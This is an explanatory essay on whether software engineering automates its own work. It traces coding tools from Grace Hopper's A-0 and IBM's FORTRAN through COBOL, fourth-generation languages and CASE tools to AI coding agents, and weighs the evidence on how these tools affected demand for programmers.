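# Is software engineering automating its own work? Coding tools and the demand for programmers, from compilers to AI agents

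## What would it mean for programmers to automate their own work?

Programmers write the instructions that computers follow, and since the early 1950s some have also written programs that do part of that job. The first included compilers, which turn notation resembling mathematics or English into the numeric instructions that a machine runs. The latest are AI systems that write, run and correct code in response to requests in ordinary language. Several generations of these tools came with a prediction that the world would soon need fewer programmers. AI has revived the prediction in a strong form, which holds that software engineering is a self-displacing occupation, meaning that its members build the tools that reduce demand for their work.

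Some programmers believe this of themselves. Goedecke (2026), in *I don't know if my job will still exist in ten years*, wrote as a senior engineer that "we're automating away our own industry". Goedecke thought it probably a kind of cosmic justice, since programming had become so lucrative by automating other people's jobs. The remark bundles three claims:

1. Programmers build the tools.
2. The tools take over programming tasks.
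3. Demand for programmers falls as a result.

Demand for programmers is the number employers want to employ at a given wage, and it shows in hiring, headcount and pay. Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. Programmers can build a tool that saves no time. A tool can do half of a programmer's work while employers hire more programmers than before. And demand could fall just as far if linguists had built the tools, though programmers would not then have displaced themselves.

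Who builds the tools is mostly a matter of record. Recently, though, Boris Cherny, who created the AI company Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, said in a talk that the tool now writes all of its own code (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). A person still approves the changes.

Researchers can judge whether tools take over programming tasks by measuring working time and finished software, with methods such as time diaries and experiments that compare programmers with and without a tool. Lines of code are a poor measure. Anthropic's code output has grown about eightfold, but Lichtenberg noted that the company cautioned this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines rewards volume.

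To tell whether the tools have changed demand for programmers, we have to compare hires, headcount and pay with an estimate of what they would have been without the tools. The share of new code that AI writes is weak evidence of a change in demand. Executives nonetheless often report that share alongside news of layoffs, and the 2026 essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* criticizes this practice at length.

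Goedecke and Cherny agree that programmers built the tools and that the tools now do much of the coding, but they disagree about demand for engineers. Goedecke expects AI to repair and maintain code as well as it writes it, which would leave little for extra engineers to do. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said that because each engineer gets more done, a lot of companies will need fewer engineers and a lot of others will need many more. Cherny, who has a product to sell, predicted 100 times as many engineers as today. His count includes everyone who writes code or has an AI write it, such as the designers and managers on his own team. Fortune (2026) reported that he also told a podcast the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of the year. The number of people who make software could therefore rise a hundredfold while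 demand for software engineers falls.

### What a programmer does

Grace Hopper directed programming research at the firm that made the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. In a talk at Louisiana State University, *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (Hopper, 1955), she gave a still-useful list of the six stages that every problem goes through: analysis, programming, coding, debugging, production running and evaluation.

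Suppose a company wants a computer to work out its weekly pay. In analysis, somebody describes how hours turn into pay, in English and with a flow diagram, and covers every case, including sick days, bonuses and employees who leave midweek. Programming, in Hopper's narrow sense, fits that description to a particular machine. Somebody decides the order in which the machine will read the time cards and where it will keep the running totals, and draws a more detailed diagram. Coding turns that diagram into instructions the computer can run. Debugging removes the mistakes. Production running is the weekly pay run itself, and in evaluation people look at the results and use them.

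In 1955, different people could handle these stages. An analyst defined the problem, a programmer drew the detailed charts, and a coder wrote out the instructions, though Hopper noted that the analyst and the programmer were sometimes the same person. The coder needed exact knowledge of the machine, which Hopper called "an extremely fast moron" because it did only what its instructions specified. Today one person commonly does most of this work. "Software engineering" now covers deciding what software should do, then designing, coding, testing, delivering and maintaining it. "Coding" still refers to one part of that work, turning a worked-out procedure into instructions that a computer can run.

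Hopper said that the computer could not assist with analysis, although in the same talk she noted that automatic coding, her term for letting the computer produce the instructions, gave analysts a catalogue of tested pieces of program to choose from. She was describing the machines of 1955. According to Lichtenberg, Cherny said that Claude Code had begun to propose features after scanning bug reports and messages from users, which is a step into analysis. How far that step goes is an empirical question.

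She also put analysis, programming and defining the problem at 85% of the time needed to prepare a program, and coding and debugging at 15%. She cited no survey for the split, and later figures vary a good deal. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a 2019 paper that summarized earlier studies, in which developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time coding. Cherny told Platformer that he used to spend about half of his day typing code and the rest talking to users, planning and debugging.

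### Compilers, coding assistants and coding agents

Since the 1940s, people have used "automatic programming" to mean any method of having a machine do part of the work that programmers did by hand. Three kinds of tool matter most here.

A compiler is a program that translates code in a high-level language, such as FORTRAN, into machine instructions by fixed rules. The programmer still has to write out the complete procedure in that language.

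A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests code while a person writes, as the early GitHub Copilot did. Cherny told Platformer that the AI coding products of 2024 were "fancy autocomplete" because the programmer wrote a little code and the tool completed the line.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, is an AI system that takes a task, reads the relevant files, writes code, runs it and corrects it with little supervision. In Hopper's terms, a compiler does coding, an assistant does fragments of coding, and an agent does coding, debugging and a good part of what she called programming.

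### The overtime rule

Hopper used payroll as an example of work that resists a standard solution. The sine of a number means the same thing on every computer, but she expected "gross pay" to need a different piece of code at every installation, because every employer pays people differently. She ended the talk by warning that nobody could yet walk up to a computer, say "write my payroll checks" and push a button.

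Somebody can now type nearly that sentence to a coding agent and get a program that runs. The program needs a rule for overtime. Suppose an employee on $20 an hour works 40 hours in a week: 10 on Monday, 10 on Tuesday, 10 on Wednesday, 6 on Thursday and 4 on Friday. A program that pays time and a half for hours beyond 40 in a week counts no overtime and pays $800. A program that pays time and a half for hours beyond 8 in a day counts 6 hours of overtime and pays $860. Both programs are free of bugs, but only one pays this employee correctly, and which one depends on the law, the employment contract and sometimes a choice the company has never made explicitly.

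An agent can read the contract and propose which overtime rule applies, and it may well be right. The coding in this example is automated, but someone at the company still has to decide which rule to use and take responsibility for the paychecks if that decision is wrong.

Hopper's split can be used to estimate roughly how much that would raise output. Suppose the payroll program takes 1,000 hours to prepare, with 850 spent working out what it should do and how, and 150 spent coding and debugging. A tool that did the 150 hours of work instantly and perfectly would let the same staff prepare about 18% more programs. If coding takes up a share *s* of working time and a tool eliminates that time, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). With Cherny's figure of one half, output doubles. Across the range from 9% to 61%, the increase runs from about a tenth at the low end to about two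 and a half times the old level at the high end. This calculation assumes that checking the tool's work takes no time and that the tool helps only with coding. Neither is quite true of agents, and the first assumption makes the estimate too high while the second makes it too low.

How many people the company will employ also depends on how many programs it orders. If it orders the same number as before, it needs fewer hours of work. If cheaper programs lead it to order 18% more, it needs the same number of hours as before, and if it orders more than that, it needs extra staff.

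### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Arguments about automation often move from tasks to jobs to occupations without distinguishing them. A task is a single piece of work, such as coding the overtime rule. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, defines a job in its *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. Looking after payroll software at one company is a job within the occupation "software developer," which includes about 1.7 million jobs in the United States.

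Task displacement occurs when a machine takes over a task that people did. The number of jobs may then fall, hold steady or rise. *Automation*, Restrepo's 2023 review of the economic research, separates two opposing effects. Automation takes work away from the people who did it, but it also lowers costs, which raises productivity. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* adds that even fully automating a task can lead to more hiring or to layoffs, depending on how much more customers buy when the price drops and how many other tasks the job contains. Proof that agents do most of the coding would therefore show that tasks had been displaced, but not how demand for programmers would change. Hopper allowed for either outcome when she said that automatic coding "may, someday, replace the coder or release him to become a programmer".

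The answer also depends on how statisticians define the occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics separates computer programmers from software developers, a split that looks a lot like Hopper's division of labor. Its *Computer Programmers* describes programmers as turning other people's designs into instructions that a computer can follow. Programmers held 121,200 jobs in 2024, and the agency expects 6% fewer by 2034, partly because of automation. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as working out what users need and designing software to meet it, and says writing code is "not their primary responsibility". Developers held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, and the agency expects 10% more by 2035.

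Official tables can therefore be used to argue either that programmers are disappearing or that their numbers are growing. The larger occupation, software developers, is the better measure of software engineering as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the two occupations' duties overlap in some businesses, and an employer who changes a programmer's title to "developer" shrinks the programmer count without anybody losing work.

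Neither forecast is strong evidence about AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the agency warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The agency also notes that new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing overall demand for it, which holds however fast technology advances.

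### Layoffs, hiring and headcount

Demand can fall without a single layoff. The definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* make it easy to see how. Employment, or headcount, is the number of people on the payroll in a given pay period. Hires are all additions to the payroll during a month. Separations are all departures, and they include quits and retirements as well as layoffs. Headcount is thus a level at one moment, while hires and separations are what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls flows, which add up over time:

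headcount at the end of a year = headcount at the start + hires − separations

If a company has 100 programmers and 12 quit or retire every year, it must hire 12 a year to stay at 100. If it hires only 4 a year, it shrinks to 92 programmers after one year and 76 after three without laying anyone off. The people it would otherwise have hired lose out, and many of them are at the start of their careers.

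Stinebrickner-Kauffman's *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* draws on interviews with more than 25 engineers, managers and other tech workers in the spring of 2025. Many said that their companies had practically stopped hiring junior engineers, and Stinebrickner-Kauffman thought AI was probably a major factor. The interviewees mostly blamed layoffs and the general slowdown in hiring on interest rates and the correction after the pandemic. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* suggests why employers would cut hiring before they cut existing staff. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale and lose knowledge of the company's systems, while ordinary turnover reduces headcount within a few years anyway. Research that looks only at layoffs can therefore miss most of the effect, and *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) estimates hires, separations and headcount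 separately.

Headcount is also an imperfect measure of demand for programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves sole proprietors and the unincorporated self-employed out of its payroll figures, so an engineer who quits to build software alone disappears from them. It counts contractors at the firm that employs them, so a bank that replaces ten staff programmers with ten contractors appears to need ten fewer. Headcount can also grow while AI reduces demand, as when a company of 100 programmers would have grown to 110 without AI but grows to 104 with it. And if employers want fewer programmers but programmers accept lower pay, part of the fall in demand will appear in wages rather than headcount.

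## What did the first compilers take over from programmers?

Compilers are the oldest case of programmers handing a large part of their work to a machine. Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote either numeric machine instructions or assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name but still needs about one line per machine step. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, called this work a "black art" in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976). A programmer had to fit the program and its data into a tiny memory and use every available trick to make it run fast enough to justify the cost of the machine. Nobody could read other people's programs well enough to adapt them, so each new problem required a program written from scratch.

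Much of the work that the first compilers took over was copying. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) recalled that in the 1940s she and her colleagues on Harvard's Mark I computer kept useful pieces of program, now called subroutines, in notebooks and copied them out by hand. On later machines, copying also required arithmetic. A subroutine's lines were numbered from 0, so a programmer who copied it into a program at line 300 had to add 300 to every address in it. A jump to line 12, for example, became a jump to line 312. Hopper said that programmers were "lousy adders" and that they also copied badly, turning a 4 into an A or a B into a 13.

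### The cost of coding by hand

In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) writes that programmers cost a computer center at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Suppose a center spends $100,000 a year on each. If debugging takes half of the machine's time, programming and debugging together cost $150,000 out of $200,000, or three quarters, which is the upper end of the range Backus gave. If debugging takes a quarter of the machine's time, the share is still above 60%, and it would rise if computers became cheaper.

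Backus said that this was one of his main reasons for proposing FORTRAN to his manager, Cuthbert Hurd, in late 1953. His memory of his motives may be unreliable after twenty years, and he admitted that he had long told a false story about where FORTRAN's mathematical notation came from. But IBM (1954) made the same economic argument at the time, in a preliminary report on FORTRAN for prospective customers. It estimated that, of every dollar spent on solving an average problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis and programming, more than 25 cents on paying people to code and debug, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, and the last 25 cents on running the finished program. Hopper (1952) had already observed in *The Education of a Computer* that once a firm had paid for its computer, the cost of programming came to the attention of vice-presidents.

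IBM based its breakdown on the assumption that coding and debugging accounted for considerably more than half of what a center paid its staff, far above Hopper's figure of 15% of preparation time. If IBM was right, a tool that eliminated both would more than double a programmer's output.

### Hopper's A-0 and A-2

In October 1951 Hopper took on the job of standardizing mathematical subroutines for the UNIVAC. She realized that the computer was good at copying and addition, which her programmers did badly. By May 1952 she had a working program, A-0, that did both.

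For each step of a calculation, a programmer using A-0 wrote a "call word" that named a subroutine in a tape library, and specified where its inputs were and where its results should go. A-0 found the subroutine, copied it into the new program, corrected its addresses and added instructions to move the numbers in and out. It kept a record of where it had put everything, so it could easily handle jumps back to an earlier step. Jumps forward were harder because the destination did not exist yet. Hopper had A-0 send each of these jumps to a reserved spot at the end of memory, then fill in the real destination when it reached that step. She took the idea from playing basketball, where she would pass to a teammate, run ahead and get the ball back.

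Hopper called A-0 a "compiler" because it compiled pieces from a library, but she said in 1978 that people would no longer call it one. It had no real language to translate and was closer to a modern linker, which joins finished pieces of code. Its successor, A-2, added a shorthand in which ADD 00X 00Y 00Z meant "add x to y and call the result z". Backus, working from a 1954 article, thought that A-2's input stayed cruder than this until after May of that year. In her 1955 talk, Hopper reported that A-2 had in some cases produced finished, debugged programs in three minutes, while other problems took as long as eighteen minutes to code. She also admitted that its library had gaps and that its programs sometimes wasted computer time. DuPont was the first customer to try it, followed by the Army Map Service and the Census Bureau.

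Hopper's A-0 compiler took over copying, address arithmetic and record-keeping. Users still had to break the problem into steps that its subroutine library could handle, and somebody had to write any missing subroutines, so Hopper overstated the case when she wrote in 1952 that "the compiling routine is the programmer".

### Why the early systems ran slowly

According to Backus, all the early automatic programming systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Most computers of the time had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number's digits separately from the position of its decimal point so that a machine can handle very large and very small values. The systems used subroutines for this arithmetic instead. Each subroutine took many instructions, and programs spent most of their time running them, so any inefficiency in how a system handled loops and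 addresses hardly mattered.

IBM's next large computer, the 704, had circuits that did floating-point arithmetic about ten times faster, so inefficiency in the rest of a program began to matter. Suppose a program spends 90 seconds on arithmetic. If the automatic version spends another 10 seconds on bookkeeping and a good hand-coded version spends 2, the automatic version takes about 9% longer overall (100 seconds instead of 92). If the arithmetic takes only 9 seconds, the totals are 19 and 11 seconds, and the automatic version takes 73% longer.

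Backus's group believed that customers might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-coded ones, so it treated the language as the easy part and put most of its effort into the compiler. High-level notations already existed. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) starts its survey with a language that Konrad Zuse designed in Germany in 1945, and by early 1954 J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT had a working compiler for algebraic formulas.

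### What FORTRAN's translator did

In 1957 Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, introduced the language with a formula for one root of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. The whole program is one statement:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF is the square root. The translator scanned the statement and gave each operation a level number based on the usual rules of algebra, such as multiplying before adding and working out parentheses first. These numbers gave an order in which the machine could carry out the operations. The translator also cut unnecessary work. Although B/2.0 appears twice, the finished program computed it only once. It also squared a number with a single multiplication instead of calling a slower routine for powers, which it would have needed if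 the exponent had been 2.01.

With A = 1, B = 6 and C = 8, the calculation comes down to seven steps:

1. Divide B by 2 and keep the result (3).
2. Multiply that result by itself (9).
3. Multiply A by C (8).
4. Subtract the product from the square (1).
5. Take the square root (1).
6. Subtract the result kept from step 1 (−2).
7. Divide by A (−2).

Most of the translator's complexity came from handling loops and arrays. An array is a numbered list, such as A(1) to A(1000). The translator had six sections. Section 1 read the program and compiled its formulas. Section 2 produced the instructions for stepping through arrays. A good hand coder reached the next item by adding a constant to the previous address instead of working out each address anew, and section 2 found the places where it could do the same. It wrote its instructions as if the 704 had plenty of index registers, the special cells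 used for such addresses, although the machine had only three. Section 3 merged the results into one program. Section 4 simulated that program, making random choices at its branches, to estimate how often each part would run. Section 5 used the estimates to assign the three real registers so that most of the time-consuming swapping of their contents happened in parts that seldom ran. Section 6 assembled the final program in binary.

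Backus recalled that the compiler's output often astonished his team, because it contained efficient rearrangements they would not have thought of themselves. So the compiler did some of the coder's work better than most coders did. But the programmer still had to choose the formula. A quadratic equation can have two roots, and this statement gives only the one with the plus sign. If A is 0, the program divides by zero, and if A*C is larger than the square of B/2.0, it has to take the square root of a negative number. The programmer had to know which root the problem required and write more statements to handle these cases.

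### Four hours against three days

The project team aimed to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. In late 1954 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, and it kept forecasting six months until it released the compiler in April 1957. By then the project had taken 18 man-years.

In one job that Backus and colleagues described, a programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual, and then wrote the program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The 704 took six minutes to turn them into about 1,000 machine instructions. The first run gave wrong results, but the program was correct after the programmer found and rewrote the faulty statement. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

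If those were eight-hour days, the coding went six times faster. The team warned that a single case is seldom good evidence about a system, particularly when its developers choose the case, and the comparison relies on the programmer's own guess about work he never did. The case also looks favorable, since it produced about 21 machine instructions per statement, compared with about 4 to 20 in the team's other early programs. The team gave the same range for the reduction in coding time, a factor of 4 to 20, but said that the reduction was hard to estimate accurately.

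*Automatic Programming*, a 1958 paper by Backus, reported that about sixty sites, with a total of 66 IBM 704s, could use FORTRAN, and that it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for those computers. In a survey of 26 sites that April, over half used it for most of their problems. Few sites kept good records of their programming costs, but the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that programmed for clients, did. Its cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN as with assembly language, just short of the original goal of less than a fifth. Part of the gap may be due to easier jobs, since the two groups of jobs were different. Still, the figure is better evidence than a programmer's guess because it comes from accounts.

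### "Virtually eliminate coding and debugging"

IBM's 1954 report said that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a claim Backus later quoted with an exclamation mark. The report used this claim to argue that customers should be able to solve problems for less than half of what they had been paying. The budget still included analysis and programming, the first item in IBM's breakdown of costs, so this was not a promise to do without programmers.

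In 1958, Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem at sites that still used assembly language. If FORTRAN cut those costs to a quarter of their former level and other costs stayed the same, the total would have fallen to between 44% and 63% of what it had been. It would have fallen by more than half only at sites where programming and debugging had made up more than two thirds of the total.

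IBM's prediction about coding was fairly close, if "coding" has its 1954 meaning of writing machine instructions. People soon called writing FORTRAN statements coding too, and that work was new. IBM was wrong about debugging. Its report made no special provision for finding errors in formulas, and suggested that programmers check a program by working backward from the FORTRAN to the original problem. Backus later called the team "hopelessly optimistic" about this. The operator's manual shipped with the compiler in 1957 had 32 pages of error stops.

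### The priesthood

Many programmers did not want compilers to take over their work. Backus wrote that they had come to see themselves as a "priesthood", guarding skills too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed small aids that reduced clerical drudgery but scorned any plan to open programming to a larger population. His account combines two distinct motives: doubt that a machine could write efficient programs and fear of losing a special position.

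Programmers' doubt about efficiency was reasonable. In IBM's own breakdown of a dollar of computing costs, 25 cents went to analysis and programming and 25 cents to running the finished program. A tool that eliminated all coding and debugging but made programs run five times slower would raise the running cost to $1.25 and the total to $1.50. Programmers had already used systems that slow. When Backus and his colleagues toured customers' sites in 1954 and 1955, their listeners mostly disbelieved them. Backus thought this was because they had heard so many glowing descriptions of systems that turned out to be clumsy. In *Transcript of Presentation*, he said that almost all programmers firmly believed no automatic system could come close to hand coding.

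The evidence for the fear about status is weaker. Backus wrote about it two decades later, after his side had won, and called his own impressions "definitely biased". But he quoted a 1954 article by J. H. Brown and John W. Carr, which reported that many professional users strongly opposed even letting people enter ordinary decimal numbers, because they believed the work could not be "turned over to the uninitiated". Converting decimal numbers takes a computer little time, so efficiency does not explain the objection well. Backus described a wish to keep the craft exclusive, but not a fear of losing jobs.

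Backus also blamed the "priesthood" of programmers for the neglect of Laning and Zierler's compiler, but his own account contains other reasons. Their system made programs run about ten times slower, and it worked only on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind machine at MIT. JAN Lee, who chaired the session at which Backus spoke in 1978, admitted that he had resisted algebraic languages as late as 1959, and said this was mostly because he hadn't understood what people could do with them.

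Managers, as well as programmers, resisted these tools. People constantly told Hopper that a computer could only do arithmetic and so could not write a program. She took 200 copies of her paper on A-0 to a conference in 1952 and carried about 100 of them home. She said that persuading managers to pay for such tools was almost as hard as persuading users, if not harder. Backus did not have this trouble with his managers at IBM.

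Once the 704 sites had a compiler whose programs ran about as fast as hand-coded ones, they adopted it within eighteen months. That suggests the speed of compiled programs had been the bigger obstacle, although managers who paid for both the computer and the programmers may have made the decision regardless of what the programmers wanted.

### What was left, and who did it

*Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of notes for a summer course at MIT, divides the preparation of a program into eight steps and classes only coding, typing and debugging as routine enough for a computer to take over. People still had to analyze the problem, plan the program and interpret the results. Hopper made a similar division, and said that her routines eliminated only "the clerical part of the job".

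The compilers also created new work. Through the summer of 1957, users across the country reported errors by telegram, letter and phone, and the FORTRAN team traced them and sent every site the corrections on punched cards. People also had to write the manuals, extend the libraries and build translators for other machines.

Compilers also changed who wrote programs. Backus's team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own. IBM argued in 1954 that much of what a FORTRAN programmer had to know was mathematics they had already learned, so many more of them could use the 704 without long and expensive training. By 1957 people with no background in programming were taking courses of one to three days. Engineers had once passed their problems to programmers, who passed charts to coders, but now an engineer could do all three jobs. Hopper had hoped for something similar in 1952, when she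 wrote that the programmer could go back to being a mathematician. Business users were more at home with words than with symbols, so she developed an English-like language for them that became one of the models for COBOL.

Programmers put some of the labor that FORTRAN saved into programs they would otherwise hardly have attempted. Backus mentioned one that played chess and another, by Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM, that proved theorems in geometry. Gelernter and Rochester expected to write the geometry program in 3,000 to 4,800 FORTRAN statements, which would produce about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people writing such programs felt the task would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with machine code.

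## Why did later tools meant to replace programmers not end the occupation?

By the end of the 1950s compilers had taken over much of the coding, so it was reasonable to ask how long anyone would need programmers. In a passage people still quote, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote around 1960 that it was "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become "all-powerful", and that computers would increasingly program themselves. This version of the sentence, which omits some words from the middle, comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Willison quotes on his programming blog. Ng strongly disagrees with the prediction.

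Simon gave no date in that sentence. He thought only that extinction was more likely than a world run by programmers, which could be true even if extinction was unlikely. He made a bolder prediction in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois (2002) examines at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations".

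But Simon added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them". If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he expected a company to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand staff, even though computers were faster at both jobs. By the same reasoning, a computer that programs better than people replaces programmers only if its advantage in programming is large compared with its advantage in other work. Simon's admirers and critics tend to quote the prediction without this argument.

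A US report from the same years made a more accurate forecast. Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* (2022) quotes the report, which predicted that employment of programmers would keep expanding "over the long run" because offices with many records would want to process them more cheaply and get reports to managers sooner.

### COBOL

COBOL was for business roughly what FORTRAN was for mathematics. In 1959 the US Department of Defense brought computer makers and large users together to agree on one language for business data processing, and they finished the first specification within a year. A company could in principle move a COBOL program to another maker's computer without rewriting it. The designers also hoped that managers would be able to read the programs, which is why a multiplication looks like this:

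`MULTIPLY HOURS-WORKED BY HOURLY-RATE GIVING GROSS-PAY.`

A payroll manager can read that line, but whoever writes the program around it must specify how many digits each quantity may have, describe the layout of the time-card file, and decide what happens when a card shows 190 hours. Managers left this work to programmers.

Programmers got more done with languages in this class. Clarke, an information-systems consultant, writes that people produced about as many lines a day as they had in assembly language, so their output rose with the number of machine instructions each line stood for. If one line replaced five, a programmer who wrote 20 lines a day did work that had taken 100. Clarke adds that the work also required less skill.

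Employers responded by looking for more programmers. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of the occupation, reports that by 1967 industry observers counted at least 100,000 programmers in the United States and saw an immediate need for 50,000 more. Around that time, *Fortune* magazine wrote that competition among employers had made programming "probably the country's highest paid technological occupation". The high pay is evidence that the shortage was real, though employers may have exaggerated it.

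### Fourth-generation languages

By the early 1980s many companies had a long backlog of programs that their staff wanted but nobody had time to write. Software firms offered a new class of language as the remedy. They called it the fourth generation, after machine code, assembly language and languages such as COBOL. The consultant James Martin summed up the promise in the title of his 1982 book, *Application development without programmers*.

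In a fourth-generation language, users describe the result they want and the system works out the steps. To list customers who owe more than $1,000, largest debt first, a COBOL programmer has to open the customer file, read one record at a time, test the balance, save the records that pass, sort them and lay out the page. A fourth-generation language needs only a sentence or two for the same job, and an accountant can learn to write them.

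Green (1984), in *Productivity in the Fourth Generation*, studied six success stories through interviews and reported that productivity had risen severalfold. Because Green chose successes, the study shows what fourth-generation methods could do where they worked, but not how often they worked.

A fourth-generation language could produce a list of debtors from a short request because somebody had already designed the database, entered the balances and decided whether a disputed invoice counted as a debt. The languages didn't work without that groundwork, so they settled into jobs where most of it was in place, mainly queries, reports and, later, websites. Professional programmers used them too, and some of their features ended up in general-purpose languages such as Python and Perl, which programmers write for a living.

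### The Last One

In February 1981 the British magazine *Personal Computer World* described The Last One, a program "which could become the last one ever written by a human being". Its creator, David James, had worked on an artificial intelligence system for seven years and had gone bankrupt in the process. His backer, Scotty Bambury, ran a tire business and had been shocked at what his computer supplier wanted to charge for changing some software.

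Tebbutt (1981), in *The Last One*, described how the tool worked. The user first defined the name, size and type of every field in the files. Next the user designed the program by choosing steps from menus, such as opening two files, taking input from the keyboard, calculating, updating both files and asking whether to go again. The Last One then prompted the user for any details the design left open, such as which field to search by and what arithmetic to do. Finally it wrote two versions of the program in BASIC, a popular language for small computers, timed them against each other and kept the better one. Most of the programs Tebbutt saw had 100 to 200 lines and took five or six minutes to generate.

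Tebbutt called the programs "absolutely bug free", but said in the same article that if one didn't work properly, the cause would be a fault of logic in the user's design. The distinction would matter little to a customer, since either kind of fault can produce wrong invoices.

The menus offered choices such as "unconditional branch" and "set index to end of file", which mean little to someone who has never programmed. Tebbutt therefore thought the product suited system designers and programmers for now, and that other users would have to "discipline their working methods". James hoped that users of a later version would only have to answer questions about their needs, and that the software would then design the files and programs itself.

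Despite the name, Tebbutt expected employment prospects to improve because cheap software would greatly expand the market. Users would try to computerize things they had never considered, since mistakes would cost little to fix. He did warn that people in data processing who failed to adapt might lose their work.

In November 1982, Library Systems Newsletter's *Micro program generators proliferate* described The Last One and two competitors as usually doubling the productivity of BASIC, after about a month of regular use to master them. That gain was useful but far from enough to end programming. *The last one* (1999), a column in the journal *Work Study*, noted that the product was no longer around and attributed this to hype.

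### Diagrams instead of code

Computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, was a late-1980s attempt to replace programmers in large organizations. Analysts drew diagrams of a company's data and of the steps that used it. The tool stored the diagrams, checked them for consistency and, in the more ambitious products, generated code from them. The main users were systems analysts and programmers.

Just before these tools reached their peak, Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that diagrams would be of little help in designing software. He observed that programmers drew flowcharts after they had written the program. Supporters of diagrams often pointed to chip design, where drawings are indispensable. Brooks replied that a drawing can capture what matters about a chip because a chip is a layered, flat object.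 A program has an order of steps, a flow of data, a pattern of timing and a web of names, and each needs a separate diagram. To make the diagrams detailed enough to generate the program, someone has to specify the whole program in them.

Software diagrams became a substantial business, so Brooks went too far in being "persuaded that nothing will" come of graphical programming. MIT Technology Review reported around 2003 that IBM had paid $2.1 billion for Rational Software, the company behind the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for software. The language was meant to let programmers reason about what software should do without getting lost in the code, so its users were still programmers.

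Visual and low-code tools let people outside the software department build systems by dragging forms, tables and approval steps onto the screen and connecting them. An office manager can build a working system for leave requests this way in an afternoon. If part-time staff accrue leave at a different rate, the manager can add a formula. But if the system must also correct last month's payroll when somebody cancels a holiday, the manager has to learn to program or call a developer.

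### Parnas's diagnosis

In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US military for years, resigned from a panel on the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Parnas (1985) set out his reasons in the eight essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. One of them, about the hope that computers would write the program themselves, includes a short explanation for this history.

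Parnas wrote that people had told him throughout his career that automatic programming would solve the software problem. The oldest paper he knew on the subject was by Saul Gorn, in the 1940s. Programmers then punched the holes in paper tape themselves, and Gorn proposed that they type a short code such as CLA and let the machine punch the right holes. By the 1950s, programmers regarded using such a tool, an assembler, as programming by hand. People later applied the phrase "automatic programming" to FORTRAN and ALGOL. Parnas concluded that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

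Parnas argued that writing a specification is programming if the specification describes a method for getting the answer. If it describes only the answer, the computer has to find a method, and he said that the resulting programs were usually "woefully inefficient". Users of The Last One had to describe a method. Its menus were a higher-level language than BASIC, and choosing from them was programming.

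Brooks agreed with Parnas but allowed for exceptions. To use a program that generates sorting routines, a person has to specify only what to sort and by which field, and some systems for solving differential equations likewise needed only a statement of the problem. Brooks thought these cases worked because people could describe the problem with a few numbers, already knew many methods of solving it, and had explicit rules for choosing among them. He could not see how to extend this to ordinary software, where problems like these are rare.

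Simon described a similar gap in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent* (1986), writing that compilers do not solve the problem of "converting a situation that is presented in an unstructured form". He thought software engineers would have to either work with AI researchers or reinvent their field.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks divides the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as having to keep track of machine addresses or wait hours for a test run. Essential difficulties are part of what is being built and remain however the program is written. One example is a company's overtime rule with an exception from an old union agreement. Brooks called much of this complexity arbitrary because it comes from human institutions that different people designed, but the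 program still has to conform to it.

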